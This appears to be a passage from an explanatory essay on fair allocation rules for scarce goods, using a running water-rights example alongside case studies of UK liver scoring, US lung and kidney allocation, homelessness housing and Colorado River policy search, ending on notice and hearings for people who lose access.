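Now suppose each unit of water earns 1 on the farm, 2 in the factory and 4 in the town, however much water each already has. Maximizing the total value would mean giving all 200 units to the town, for a value of 800. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Energy Resource Allocations* (2024) defines the *price of fairness* as the fraction of this maximum that is lost under another rule.

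| Rule | Total value | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest total | 0 + 0 + 800 = 800 | 0% |
| Equal losses | 0 + 100 + 600 = 700 | 12.5% |
| Proportional | 33 + 133 + 400 = 567 | 29% |
| Talmudic | 50 + 150 + 300 = 500 | 37.5% |
| Equal awards | 67 + 133 + 267 = 467 | 42% |
| Strict priority | 100 + 200 + 0 = 300 | 62.5% |

The order of the rows depends on the town having both the largest claim and the best use. If a unit earned 4 on the farm and 1 in the town, the greatest possible total would be 600. Strict priority would reach that total, while equal losses would have a price of 58 percent. The term "price" is also slightly misleading, because it can make a rule look wasteful for protecting something the total leaves out. Das warns that the greatest total may be the wrong benchmark even for institutions whose goal looks utilitarian.

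These figures also hold only if nobody trades. Under strict priority, the town starts with nothing, but it would pay up to 4 for a unit that earns 1 on the farm or 2 in the factory. At a price of 3, the town buys all 200 units for 600. The farm and the factory collect 300 each, and the town keeps 200 of the 800 it earns. Without the sale, the farm would have earned 100, the factory 200 and the town nothing, so all three gain and the total reaches its maximum.

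An allocator that gave the town the water would produce the same 800, but the town would keep all of it. The starting division determines who gets paid, even when it doesn't affect where the water ends up. On a real river, the cost of arranging the sale would reduce the gain, as Hagerty found in California.

### Between the greatest total and the worst-off

Many designers want some of the greatest total and some protection for whoever does worst. A family of objectives called alpha-fairness lets them choose a point between the two with one number, α. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, write the objective as:

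maximize Σ uᵢ^(1−α) / (1−α)

Here uᵢ is the benefit that user i receives. When α = 1, the formula would divide by zero, so the sum of the logarithms of the benefits replaces it. When α = 0, the objective is the sum of the benefits. As α grows, the result approaches a worst-off-first rule, which raises the lowest benefit as far as it can, then the next lowest, and so on.

*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) explains α as a rate of exchange between two people. If one has a benefit of 50 and the other has 100, a small gain for the poorer person justifies a loss to the richer one up to (100/50)^α times as large. The loss can be as large as the gain at α = 0, twice as large at α = 1 and four times as large at α = 2.

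The next table applies the formula to the 200 units. The last column shows the *price of efficiency*, the percentage by which the lowest benefit falls short of its highest possible value. That value is 100, because the farm claims only 100 units and each is worth 1.

| α | Farm | Factory | Town | Total value | Price of fairness | Lowest benefit | Price of efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
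| 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 800 | 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 29 | 57 | 114 | 600 | 25% | 29 | 71% |
| 1 | 67 | 67 | 67 | 467 | 42% | 67 | 33% |
| 2 | 91 | 64 | 45 | 400 | 50% | 91 | 9% |
| Worst-off first | 100 | 67 | 33 | 367 | 54% | 100 | 0% |

Setting α = 1 gives the same result as equal awards. Above 1, the user who gets the least benefit from each unit receives the most water. That makes sense if the user is a poor farmer, but the formula would treat a rich owner with a bad crop the same way, because it counts only the benefit from this water.

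*Fair Allocation with Initial Utilities* (2026) argues that most research on fair allocation ignores people's starting positions and that these should be taken into account. Suppose the farm already has a benefit of 200 from other income, and the allocator counts it. The worst-off-first rule then gives the farm 29 units instead of 100, and gives the factory 114 and the town 57.

The possible losses grow with the number of users. Bertsimas and colleagues show that in the worst case, the share of the greatest possible total that is achieved shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−α/(α+1)), where n is the number of users. Going from 25 users to 100 would halve that share at α = 1 and cut it by about 60 percent at α = 2. Bertsimas and colleagues suggest choosing α once, as a long-term policy. In their example, landing slots are reassigned in bad weather, and airlines with competing interests would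 be unlikely to accept a balance that changed with every storm.

### Splitting, merging and exaggerating claims

All these rules take the claims as given, but users can split or merge them. Under equal awards, the town could register as three separate users claiming 100 each. Five users would then receive 40 units apiece, and the town's total would rise from 67 to 120. Under equal losses, users can gain by merging. If the farm and the factory filed one claim for 300, they would receive 100 between them instead of 50. O'Neill proved that, under a few standard conditions, only the proportional rule gives no advantage to splitting or merging.

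However, the proportional rule does nothing to stop users from exaggerating their claims. Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne (2026), in *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents*, note that under all the standard rules, a larger claim never reduces a user's award and often increases it. Authorities respond by demanding evidence and punishing false claims, but providing evidence costs honest users money too. Zumer and colleagues asked which costs would make a truthful claim every user's best choice.

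Under the proportional rule, people report honestly only if true claims are free to prove and each false unit costs the claimant at least as much as a unit is worth. With three users, the equal-awards and equal-losses rules have the same requirement. A variant of the Talmudic rule applies equal awards until everyone has a third of their claim, and equal losses after that. Its requirements are much looser: people report honestly as long as proving a true unit costs no more than a third of what a unit is worth and a false unit costs at least two-thirds. With 200 units to divide, the variant happens to give exactly the proportional amounts, so the two rules would treat the farm, factory and town differently only in wetter or drier years.

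If proving a claim is expensive, a rule that seems fair may still deter honest claimants, so a designer has to plan the allocation formula and the application form together.

### Settled claims as weights or constraints

An allocator can respect the farm's old right, which is a settled claim, in two very different ways. One is to give the claim a weight, so that each unit of benefit to the farm counts for more. If the weight is 3, a unit of water counts as 3 on the farm and 4 in the town, so the farm still gets nothing. If the weight is raised to 5, the farm gets its full 100 units.

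But a large enough benefit elsewhere can always outweigh a weighted claim. Suppose the river falls to 100 units and a hospital needs 30, worth 6 each. If the farm's claim has a weight of 5, the farm gives up 30 units to the hospital. If the claim is a constraint instead, the allocator must fill it before considering anyone's benefit. The farm then keeps all 100 units and the hospital gets none, even if the 30 it needs are worth 6,000 each.

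The hospital case is the best argument for weights. Old claims differ in strength, and few people think an old claim should override every possible need. Using weights also makes the designer state how much a claim is worth compared with other goods, so others can dispute the number.

The best argument for constraints is that a farmer can plan around them. Under a weight, the farm's supply depends on the value of every other use on the river, including uses that don't exist yet. The allocator also has to measure those values, and every user has a reason to exaggerate their own. With a constraint, the farmer needs only a gauge and a copy of the water right to check whether the allocator has complied. The town can still buy the water at a price the farmer accepts.

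It is not always obvious whether a programmer has written a strict priority or a weighted trade-off. California's DWRAT program used weights based on rank to imitate strict priority. The weights failed when several junior right holders could use the same water and their combined weight exceeded that of a senior right holder.

Texas's emergency transfers fall between the two, since the holder can lose the water but is paid for it. Under a plain weight, the farm in the example loses 30 units and receives nothing. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) argues more generally that weighting people by what they stand to lose makes their exposure visible but cannot by itself settle questions of rights or compensation.

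### The strongest cases for efficiency and for need

Any allocation that produces less than the greatest possible total denies someone a benefit they could have had. Bertsimas and colleagues concede that it is difficult to argue against an organ system that adds the most years of life. A larger total can also make everyone better off when the people who gain can pay those who lose, as happened when the town bought the water. The argument for efficiency is weaker when the losers cannot be compensated. This is usually the case with organs, since a patient who dies on the waiting list gains nothing from the years added to other people's lives.

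Transplant systems commonly treat the sickest patients first, even though treating healthier people earlier might produce better results overall. Das explains that passing over the sickest would make people feel that society might abandon them too. On this view, need-based allocation benefits everyone who might one day be desperate, and counting only each patient's extra years leaves out that benefit. Lotteries and queues are appealing because they treat everyone alike, but Moon and Guha note that these methods may be ethically or politically impossible when some people's needs are far more acute than others'.

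However, serving need first can greatly reduce the total benefit from the resources, a loss known as the price of fairness. According to Das, one study found that this loss was often smaller when resources went to those who would gain most than when the most vulnerable came first. This may help explain why hospitals accept triage in a pandemic but not in normal times.

### A layered rule from water law

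Water law rarely chooses just one of these aims. It gives each of them a place in a sequence, which a programmer could write as follows:

1. Load the current claims, tiers and protected minimums, and remove any agreement or trade that has expired.
2. Supply every protected minimum. If there is too little for all of them, divide the supply in proportion to the minimums and stop.
3. Go through the tiers from highest to lowest, and fill every remaining claim in a tier before moving on. When the supply can't fill a tier, divide what is left in proportion to its unfilled claims.
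4. Save the result as the default division.
5. Apply any agreement among users who accept different amounts. Reject it if anyone who did not sign would receive less than the default.
6. Apply trades on the same condition, and don't let anyone sell a protected minimum.
7. Record the default, agreements, trades and payments separately, each with its expiry date.

In the running example, suppose the town needs 50 units for drinking water. The farm's and the factory's rights date from the same decade, so lawmakers put both in the top tier and the town in the second. The factory has agreed to give the town 40 units for two years in exchange for a share in a new water-recycling plant. The farm sells the town 30 units for one season at a price of 3.

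| Step | Farm | Factory | Town | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected minimum | 0 | 0 | 50 | 200 |
| Top tier shares the other 150 (default) | 50 | 100 | 50 | 450 |
| Agreement moves 40 from factory to town | 50 | 60 | 90 | 530 |
| Sale moves 30 from farm to town | 20 | 60 | 120 | 620 |
| Same river after both expire | 50 | 100 | 50 | 450 |

The program stops at 620. It could reach 800 only by taking water from the farm and the factory without their consent. If they later sell the rest, the total will rise. The table leaves out the value of the recycling plant, which may be why the factory signed.

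Several numbers in this program are political choices. Putting the farm and the factory in the same tier shifts 33 units from the farm to the factory, compared with strict date order. The town's minimum then takes 17 units from the farm and 33 from the factory. The steps do not include a rule for whether the town pays for those 50 units, and California and Texas differ on this point.

Tiers also keep some of the harshness of strict priority. Without its minimum, the town would receive nothing by default, and a slightly later date can move a user from the top tier to the one below. The program also allocates water only to the claims on its list, so a tribe whose right no court has measured would again get no water.

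### Learning an objective from past decisions

A designer could train a system to copy officials' past decisions instead of writing down priorities, weights and minimums. St George's Hospital Medical School in London tried an early version of this in the 1970s. A staff member studied how colleagues chose applicants to interview, then adjusted a program until its scores correlated 90 to 95 percent with theirs. The school hoped to save work and make selection more consistent. By 1982, the program did all the initial screening.

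*A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a medical-journal editorial that the AI Incident Database reproduces, describes the bias that the program had copied from the selectors. The program inferred race from surnames and birthplaces, and it gave women and members of ethnic minorities a lower chance of an interview regardless of their academic record. As many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have missed an interview for this reason. Because the program had added no bias of its own, checking it against the selectors' decisions would have shown that it worked. Many of the staff did not know what it contained.

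Even a fair record does not show why officials decided as they did. If a system sees only that the farm received 100 units, the factory 100 and the town none, it cannot tell whether the officials were following dates, serving the smallest claim first, or maximizing a weighted total in which benefits to the farm, factory and town counted 9, 4 and 1 times. But if the town found a use worth 10 a unit, the weighted total would put the town first, while date order would still leave it with nothing. If the officials were following dates, a system that learned the weights would let a valuable enough use override a constraint, and people might not notice until the next drought.

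In *What Do Policies Value?*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) distinguish between choosing people because they may benefit more and choosing them because the decision-maker may care more about them. They estimate how much each household gains from a program, then look for the weights that would explain who received it. They applied the method to PROGRESA, a Mexican anti-poverty program that gave priority to Indigenous households. These households also gained more from the program, and the calculation implied that it placed a lower weight on their welfare than on other people's. A system trained only on who was selected could have inferred a higher weight. The method is useful for auditing old decisions, but the weights it finds describe what officials did and are not a reason to keep doing it.

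### Objectives for people who disagree

Asking people what they want can introduce the same prejudices as copying what officials did, although it seems better. Das cites the Seattle committee that chose dialysis patients in the 1960s, which relied heavily on judgments of social worth, particularly economic status. Disagreement and indecision are also widespread among participants in studies of kidney allocation, even under controlled conditions (*Who Gets the Kidney?*, 2025).

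Their answers can depend on what the designer shows them. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which 458 online participants chose which of two homeless households should get longer-term housing. Some favored the household with the higher risk of becoming homeless again, and others favored the one with the lower risk. Seeing an algorithm's risk predictions moved undecided participants toward the lower-risk household.

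Pokharel and colleagues also had language models rank real households in St. Louis. The rankings differed between runs of the same model, between models, and from the official vulnerability scores. Newer models may be more consistent, but their rankings would still follow priorities that nobody had chosen unless someone wrote an objective into the instructions.

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) offers a better way to ask people about their priorities. It argues that questions about which patient should get a heart mix up ends and means. The researchers instead asked 26 people from academic communities to compare the results of whole policies, such as one that saves more people on the waiting list and another that gives more hearts to disadvantaged patients. After about 40 comparisons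 per person, an algorithm estimated how much weight each participant gave to six goals.

| Goal | Average weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Share of patients who get a transplant within a year | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplants for patients who are biologically hard to match | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Transplants for patients from disadvantaged communities | 0.09 | 0.08 |
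| Shorter distances for donor hearts | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The weights predicted 76 percent of participants' answers to ten further questions. The researchers then trained a policy on the average weights and tested it in a simulation based on US records from 2019. The policy achieved 95 percent of the score possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66 percent for current US rules.

That is a large improvement on the chosen objective, but the average doesn't show how much the participants disagreed. For patients who are hard to match, the standard deviation is larger than the average, so a few participants must have cared about them a great deal and many hardly at all. Because the goals are weighted, a large enough gain in one can also make up for a loss in another. The researchers put all six on scales from 0 to 1, and a gain of 0.025 in years of life is enough to offset a drop of 0.1 in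 transplants for disadvantaged communities. Participants who thought those transplants should never fall below some level could say so in an optional written explanation, but the explanations did not affect the weights.

Designers can offer several policies instead of averaging the disagreement into one. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) proposes computing a small portfolio of policies, each suited to a different balance between the total and the worst-off, so that decision-makers can compare their effects. The alpha-fairness table is a simple portfolio of this kind. In *What is the general Welfare?*, Manski (2025) expects that writing rival ideas of equity as formulas will reduce confusion but not end the disagreement.

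A portfolio can only offer choices among the goals that someone thought to include. None of the six goals in the heart study gives patients credit for time already waited. Participants could not correct this through their answers because none of the comparisons included such credit.

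## What happened when algorithms allocated organs, housing and other goods

Most adults on Britain's liver transplant list get no credit for time waited. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, explains that counting waiting time would not save more people on the list, get more years of use from each liver or extend patients' lives. Health systems differ widely in how much weight they give to a patient's place in the queue, which is the closest thing in medicine to an established claim.

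Elster calls the study of such differences local justice. Das, who follows Elster, describes how draft boards, transplant networks and other institutions have long struggled to decide whom to put first. Some go by need, and others by waiting time, age, influence or lottery. Computer scientists have mostly taken their objectives from economics, usually the greatest total benefit. An outsider who installs that objective may override a principle that a field has followed for decades. Das adds that decisions can each be fair by local standards and still, taken together, disadvantage one group, which might come last in several fields at once.

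### Britain's liver score

Before 2018, UK transplant centers received livers from their own regions and generally gave them to the patients in greatest need, according to *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues. In 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body in charge, began offering livers from donors with fatal brain injuries, about half of the total, to named patients nationwide. It considered three groups to put first: the sickest patients, those who would live longest with a new liver, and those whose lives a transplant would extend the most. It chose the third.

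Whenever a liver becomes available in the UK, a program gives each patient a Transplant Benefit Score based on 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. The score is how long the patient is predicted to survive with that liver minus how long they are predicted to survive without a transplant, counting only the next five years. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, report that the developers chose the five-year limit because they had no readily available data on longer survival.

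The limit can reverse the ranking, as this example with invented figures (in years) shows.

| Patient | Survival without a transplant | Survival with one | Gain over a lifetime | Gain within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 3 | 40 | 37 | 2 |
| Aged 65 | 1 | 15 | 14 | 4 |

Under the scheme, the older patient gets the liver even though the younger one would gain far more. A patient group warned about this in 2015, three years before the scheme began.

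The scheme was meant to rank patients by benefit, but the limit also made it rank them mostly by need. About 85 percent of patients survive five years after a transplant, so predicted survival with a new liver is nearly the same for everyone. Among adults assessed in Edinburgh, median predicted survival with a transplant was 1,599 days for those aged 60 or over and 1,573 for those aged 25 to 49. Without a transplant, the medians were 263 and 861 days, although the two groups were equally ill by standard measures. Nearly all of the difference in scores therefore comes from predicted survival without a transplant.

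Whether younger patients were treated unfairly depends on whether fairness means equal waits or an equal risk of dying on the list. Before the change, patients aged 26 to 39 waited an average of 172 days, about 40 days longer than those over 60. By 2023, the gap was 156 days, according to BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*. (The figures show a roughly fourfold increase in the gap, not in the wait.) Over the same period, death rates on the list became roughly equal across age groups, so an allocator trying to equalize that risk would call the change a success.

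The score also wrongly predicted that a patient with liver cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without it, so cancer patients rarely received livers through the score in its first three years. The developers had fitted separate models to the two groups, using different data, and neither model looked wrong by itself. Researchers found the problem by running simulated patients through both. NHS Blood and Transplant re-estimated the score in October 2022.

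The age problem became widely known through Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient with cystic fibrosis. She learned by accident that the score existed, according to a 2023 Financial Times account retold by Narayanan and colleagues. Her liver doctors knew little about it and could neither override it nor appeal. She worked out how it treated younger people by using an online calculator built by a team under Ewen Harrison, a surgeon who had studied the score. The models were ordinary regressions, but a more advanced technique designed to predict outcomes over the same five years would have had the same fault.

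The scheme has a good record on its other aim. Deaths on the waiting list fell in its first two years, and survival after transplant did not get worse. Narayanan and colleagues suspect the improvement came from assessing need better, or from sharing livers nationally, which would have helped under almost any score.

Counting days alive also leaves out quality of life. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, includes the account of someone who waited more than three years and had to give up work: "I wasn’t living; I was existing." Another patient had an itch so severe that sleep was almost impossible. Conditions like that may not threaten life soon, so days alive is not a useful measure for ranking these patients, and the scheme uses waiting time, a form of seniority, instead.

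A formal review of the scheme produced a draft in 2025. According to *NLOS*, the charity PSC Support's response, the reviewers wanted a simpler score based on need, with adjustments for quality of life and certain diagnoses. Age would no longer count by itself. They also proposed a public calculator and a way to appeal. If the health service adopts these proposals, it will return to the principle that most national transplant systems already follow. The charity complained that some agreed changes to the old scheme had gone more than five years without being made. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, who had co-written critical studies of the score, would help lead the review's implementation in 2026.

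### Lungs and the missing blood types

In the United States, a new system for allocating donor lungs harmed a group of patients it was designed to help. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the country's rules for distributing organs under a federal contract, replaced geographic boundaries for lungs with a points system on March 9, 2023. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* lists six components of the score, including expected survival on the waiting list and after a transplant. Patients who are biologically hard to match also get points. These include people with type O blood, who can accept lungs only from type O donors, even though type O lungs can go to patients of any blood type.

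Simulations had predicted more lung transplants for type O patients. In the first three months, transplants for these patients fell from 308 to 276, even though the total for all patients rose, according to OPTN's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants*. In July 2023 the network found that the prediction was wrong because the simulation had not screened out donors with incompatible blood.

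For example, a type A patient might rank just above a type O patient when two sets of lungs become available, first type O and then type A. The type A patient takes the first set, and the faulty simulation gives the second to the type O patient. In a hospital, the type O patient couldn't use type A lungs and would keep waiting. Ranking water users without a map similarly assigns people water that can never reach them.

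On September 27, the network gave blood type more weight. OPTN's *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent* reports that the transplant rate for type O candidates then rose from 218 to 263 per 100 patient-years, close to its level before the points system. The overall rate rose 16 percent in the first year, and later monitoring found fewer deaths on the waiting list. But according to a 2024 newspaper report carried by ArcaMax, a group of surgeons called the episode "deeply troubling" and criticized the network for releasing so little information about it. The surgeons and the network disagreed about how many patients the error had affected.

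The network planned to eventually use a version of the points system for every organ, according to Medical Xpress (2024). Researchers are still improving the simulations, most recently in *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies* (2026).

### Giving back lost waiting time

American kidney patients earn priority by waiting, and their waiting time generally starts when they begin dialysis or when their estimated kidney function falls to 20 on the standard scale. For decades, common formulas raised the estimate for Black patients by 16 to 18 percent, as HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* explains. The adjustment came from studies in the 1990s that attributed a difference in blood tests to Black patients having greater muscle mass. A Black patient whose true figure was 18 could therefore be estimated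 at 21 and would earn no waiting time until the disease got worse.

The OPTN banned such formulas in July 2022. In January 2023 it ordered hospitals to backdate the waiting times of Black patients whom the formulas had delayed. HealthDay (2026) reports that 21,119 patients had regained waiting time by June 2025, with a median of 1.7 years. The longest correction was more than 21 years.

A study of 181,314 patients found that the policy raised the transplant rate for Black patients by 5.3 per 1,000 listings. If all those kidneys had come from other patients, who made up 69 percent of the list, their rate would have fallen by about 2.4 per 1,000. Instead it rose by 0.6, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The president of the British Transplantation Society told the BBC that adjusting the liver score to favor one group would inevitably disadvantage another. That is true of any single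 kidney, but the researchers could not detect a loss to other patients, either because it was spread too thinly or because an increase in supply offset it.

Both groups' rates then declined slightly, at the same pace. This shared decline doesn't show that the policy wore off, though HCPLive's headline describes the gains as stalled.

Backdating a kidney patient's wait resembles recognizing a tribe's 1868 water right, because both add a claim that should have been on the list all along. In the invented river example, the lowest-priority town lost all its water to the correction. Correcting the kidney list affects many patients, but each may drop only a few places. A town can also be last in line again every summer.

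The remedy depended on old records. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that 274 Black patients at one transplant center were eligible for review, but 104 lacked the laboratory results they needed. Only 109 received time back, and nine had died. The policy also doesn't help people who never got onto the list. The OPTN tightened its rules for continuing reviews in September 2025, and lawsuits over the old formula were still ongoing in February 2026, according to Daily Journal's *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit* (2026).

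### When officials skip the list

A corrected waiting time helps only if officials follow the ranking. A New York Times investigation, published in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025), described a kidney going to a man 3,557 places below the patient at the top of the list. In 2024, officials skipped people on the list in nearly 20 percent of transplants from deceased donors, about six times as often as a few years earlier.

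Officials can have a good reason to abandon the ranking. A donated kidney deteriorates, and if doctors keep turning it down, offering it to everyone in order could waste it. Water law has the same exception in the futile call. The exception depends on evidence that the person with priority can't or won't use the resource, and for kidneys that evidence has become much weaker. Yu (2026), in *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?*, reports that the median point at which officials abandoned the ranking fell from 393 places down the list to 28.

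The federal health department launched a public dashboard of patients skipped for organ transplants in August 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*. The transplant network had agreed on a definition of skipping only that June. An AI allocator that a hospital trained on 2024 records would have learned partly from the official ranking and partly from thousands of decisions to ignore the ranking.

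### Homes for the most vulnerable or the most helped

Most American homelessness agencies put the most vulnerable people first. Some leave the choice to a case officer, and others have used scores from a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT. Das notes doubts about how accurately it measures vulnerability, and reports that people in Los Angeles have given false answers to raise their scores. OrgCode, the consultancy behind the questionnaire, announced in 2020 that it would phase it out, and communities have since been turning to other tools.

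Even a better questionnaire would not settle whether agencies should rank households by vulnerability. In this invented example, an agency has one apartment, and three households want it.

| Household | Chance of having a home in a year, without the apartment | With the apartment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| B | 40% | 80% | 40 points |
| C | 70% | 95% | 25 points |

Household A gets the apartment under "most vulnerable first," B gets it under "most helped first," and C gets it under a rule based on the best final outcome. If 100 agencies faced this choice and helped B instead of A, about 20 more households would have homes a year later. People who favor A can reply that a 90 percent risk of homelessness gives a household a stronger claim than a 60 percent risk, even if the apartment is less likely to prevent it.

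Helping the most helped first does not always produce the greatest total either. Suppose the agency has an apartment and a rent subsidy. One household would gain 50 points from the apartment or 45 from the subsidy, and another would gain 40 or 10. If the agency starts with the largest gain, the first household gets the apartment and the second gets the subsidy, for a total of 60. Swapping them raises the total to 85. This may be why Das treats the medical triage rule as a separate principle instead of a rough version of maximizing the total. The rule often has a lower price of fairness than "most vulnerable first", but a community still has to decide which loss to accept.

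An agency that ranks households by vulnerability has to predict what will happen to them without help. To rank them by gain, it must also predict what would happen with each service it could offer. Researchers have estimated this from past records, but some kinds of household rarely received certain services, so the records contain little evidence of how those services would affect them. The predictions may therefore be worst for people whom the old system neglected. Similarly, of the three goals that British liver doctors considered, benefit is the hardest to check, because no patient both has the transplant and goes without it.

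### Letting a program search for river policies

The liver score and the housing questionnaire rank people. On the Colorado River, the Bureau of Reclamation and university researchers have instead used algorithms to look for rules that people might then adopt. A search program proposes a policy that specifies, for example, how low Lake Mead must fall before cuts begin and how large the cuts should be. A model of the river then simulates the policy over many possible sequences of wet and dry years. The program keeps the policies that do best, varies them and tests the new versions.

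The search has several goals, including keeping the reservoirs above dangerous levels and keeping shortages small and rare. It doesn't combine these into one score, and it discards a policy only if another does at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. Suppose policy X has an average shortage of 0.9 million acre-feet and leaves the lake too low in 10 percent of years. Policy Y's figures are 1.2 million and 4 percent, and policy Z's are 1.3 million and 6 percent. The program drops Z because Y is better on both, and leaves people to choose between X and Y.

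This avoids hiding the trade-off in a weight, but it can still hide who loses. If the goal is to keep shortages small for the lower states as a whole, a cut to Phoenix counts the same as an equal cut to an irrigation district. The Bureau compared those losses separately, in the workbooks that divided a shortage under eight rules. In 2026, the states and the federal government were still negotiating how to divide shortages, long after the search programs had produced plenty of good operating policies. A search of thousands of options can still miss the one people care about if none of its goals distinguishes that option from the rest.

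### Language models asked to choose

Researchers have also asked language models to choose recipients directly. In *Street-Level AI*, the models ranked St. Louis households inconsistently. But when Pokharel and colleagues showed them two households at a time, the models' choices broadly resembled those of ordinary people. Both findings can be true because a list of 100 households contains 4,950 pairs. A model that reversed its choice on only 5 percent of them between runs would change the order of about 250 pairs, and one of those changes could decide whether a family near the cut-off gets a home.

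*Who Gets the Kidney?* found less agreement on transplants, where the models weighed patients' characteristics quite differently than human participants did. The models also nearly always named a recipient, even when the researchers let them flip a coin, whereas people were often undecided. Training the models on a small number of human answers brought them closer to people on both points. Such training could make a model more acceptable to the public it learns from, but the model would also learn whatever that public gets wrong, as St George's program did from its selectors.

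Wording is a more practical worry, because the models in Shi and colleagues' simulation responded to threats and temptations. Even a case worker who isn't trying to influence the model could help some clients at the expense of others by writing vividly. A safer design would have the model extract facts from the file, such as household size or a medical condition, and have a published rule rank the clients. Staff could then check each fact against the file, which is much easier than checking why a model ranked one family above another.

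### How far the comparison with water goes

The best argument for ranking water users by date was that it encouraged them to build canals. This argument applies poorly to transplant lists, because there is no reason to encourage people to fall ill sooner. Patients do rely on their place in line. Sarah Meredith moved from Devon to Cambridge to be closer to the hospital, and others give up work while they wait. Their reliance is a good reason to keep the rules steady and give notice of changes, but it does not give them a right to go ahead of someone with greater need.

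Waiting time is also less informative than it seems. In the kidney case, it depended on a faulty formula as well as on how long the patient had been ill. People can also reach a specialist late for many reasons that laboratory records don't show, and then nobody can backdate their wait. Waiting time works best for choosing among people whose need is otherwise similar, or whose need the allocator can't measure, such as the liver patient kept awake by itching.

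Trade is even less able to correct a poor allocation of organs or housing. A town with a junior water right can buy water from a farm, so a poor initial division need not last. Das lists organs, help for homeless people and places at elite schools as goods for which most societies have rejected markets, though Iran allows kidney sales. A liver patient whom the score ranks too low cannot buy a liver. Because trade cannot recover any total benefit lost through the ranking, the first allocation has to be right more often than it does on a river. Texas's compromise, in which a city takes a farmer's water and pays for it, is not available either, because money cannot replace the years a patient would have lived.

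Need also varies more among patients than among water users. California can promise everyone 55 gallons a day in a drought because that takes only a small part of the available water, but a liver can't be divided into small shares that would keep every patient alive. The closest thing transplant systems have to a protected minimum is a separate urgent list, such as Britain's for people whose liver has suddenly failed, but each person treated from such a list receives a whole organ that another patient then goes without.

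Mistakes in allocating organs need to be corrected faster than mistakes in allocating water, because patients can die before the correction. In Idaho, a revised forecast in July let officials lift a curtailment, although farmers could not recover the crops they had already abandoned. Restoring waiting time could not help the nine kidney patients who had died before their hospital reviewed them. Expiry dates make water agreements easier to accept, but they are too slow as a safeguard for organs. The American lung network found and corrected its blood-type error within seven months because it had scheduled a check after three months. Britain completed a review ten years after the patient group warned about age.

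Publishing an explicit ranking helps in both fields. The Scott River's diverters could challenge a gauge reading because they knew the limit, and Meredith could challenge the liver score once she found a calculator. Exceptions also need to be public, with a test for when they apply. Britain's liver scheme allowed no appeals, while American officials bypassed the kidney list so freely that a patient's place on it meant little. Patients can't tell why someone else came first when there are too few exceptions or too many.

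Tests by group carry over best, if someone chooses the right groups. Total lung transplants rose while type O patients received fewer, just as the combined figure for all tribes on the Colorado hid opposite effects on different reservations. A standard audit by race and sex could have missed the blood-type error, and it would not have covered cancer patients for whom the liver score predicted longer survival because they had tumors. Patients and doctors often know which groups to check. The charity that wrote about the five-year limit in 2015 needed only a description of what the program predicted, not access to the program itself.

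## What is owed to those who are cut off

Critics of Britain's liver score could object before it took effect, but people who lose water or care usually learn of the decision only when it affects them. What they can do then depends on the law. Western water law offers seven kinds of protection: notice, reasons, access to the data and the model, a hearing, correction of errors, a replacement supply and payment. All of them take time or money, and on a river, delay usually leaves someone else short of water.

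### Notice, reasons and data

In 2021, California's water board published draft curtailment rules for the Russian River on June 5 and issued its first orders under them on August 2, 58 days later. In 2022, it published the draft on April 1 and left more time for comments. The process took 90 days, but the cuts began on June 30, more than a month earlier than the year before. Much less water is lost during the notice period if the agency gives notice before the river runs low.

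When water rights are ranked by date, the reason for cutting someone off can be very short. Idaho's 2024 order gave the canals' forecast shortfall and a cut-off date, so a farmer could check the date and dispute the forecast. Giving these reasons causes almost no delay, because the agency has to calculate both figures anyway.

An agency can also provide access to the data easily by publishing it in advance, as California now does with its allocation code. Otherwise people may have to wait for a legal case to test the figures. In 2015 the California board accused two irrigation districts of taking water that was not available to them. A hearing showed that its prosecutors could not prove either case, and the board dropped both in 2016, long after the irrigation season had ended.

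### A hearing before the cut or after it

The Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process covers water rights, and California's constitution has a similar clause. Green Nylen and colleagues explain that the right to a hearing depends on what the agency is doing. When it adopts a general rule for a watershed, nobody is entitled to an individual hearing, even if the rule will ruin them. The U.S. Supreme Court's reason is that when a rule affects more than a few people, it is impractical to give them all a direct say in it. When the agency applies the law to one person's facts, such as by accusing a farmer of breaking a curtailment order, that person is entitled to a hearing.

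The hearing does not always have to come before the cutoff. In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 case about disability benefits, the Supreme Court told judges to weigh how serious the loss is, how far a better procedure would reduce the risk of a mistake, and how much that procedure would burden the government and the public. California's courts also consider the dignity of the person affected, though Green Nylen and colleagues find it hard to tell whether this changes any results.

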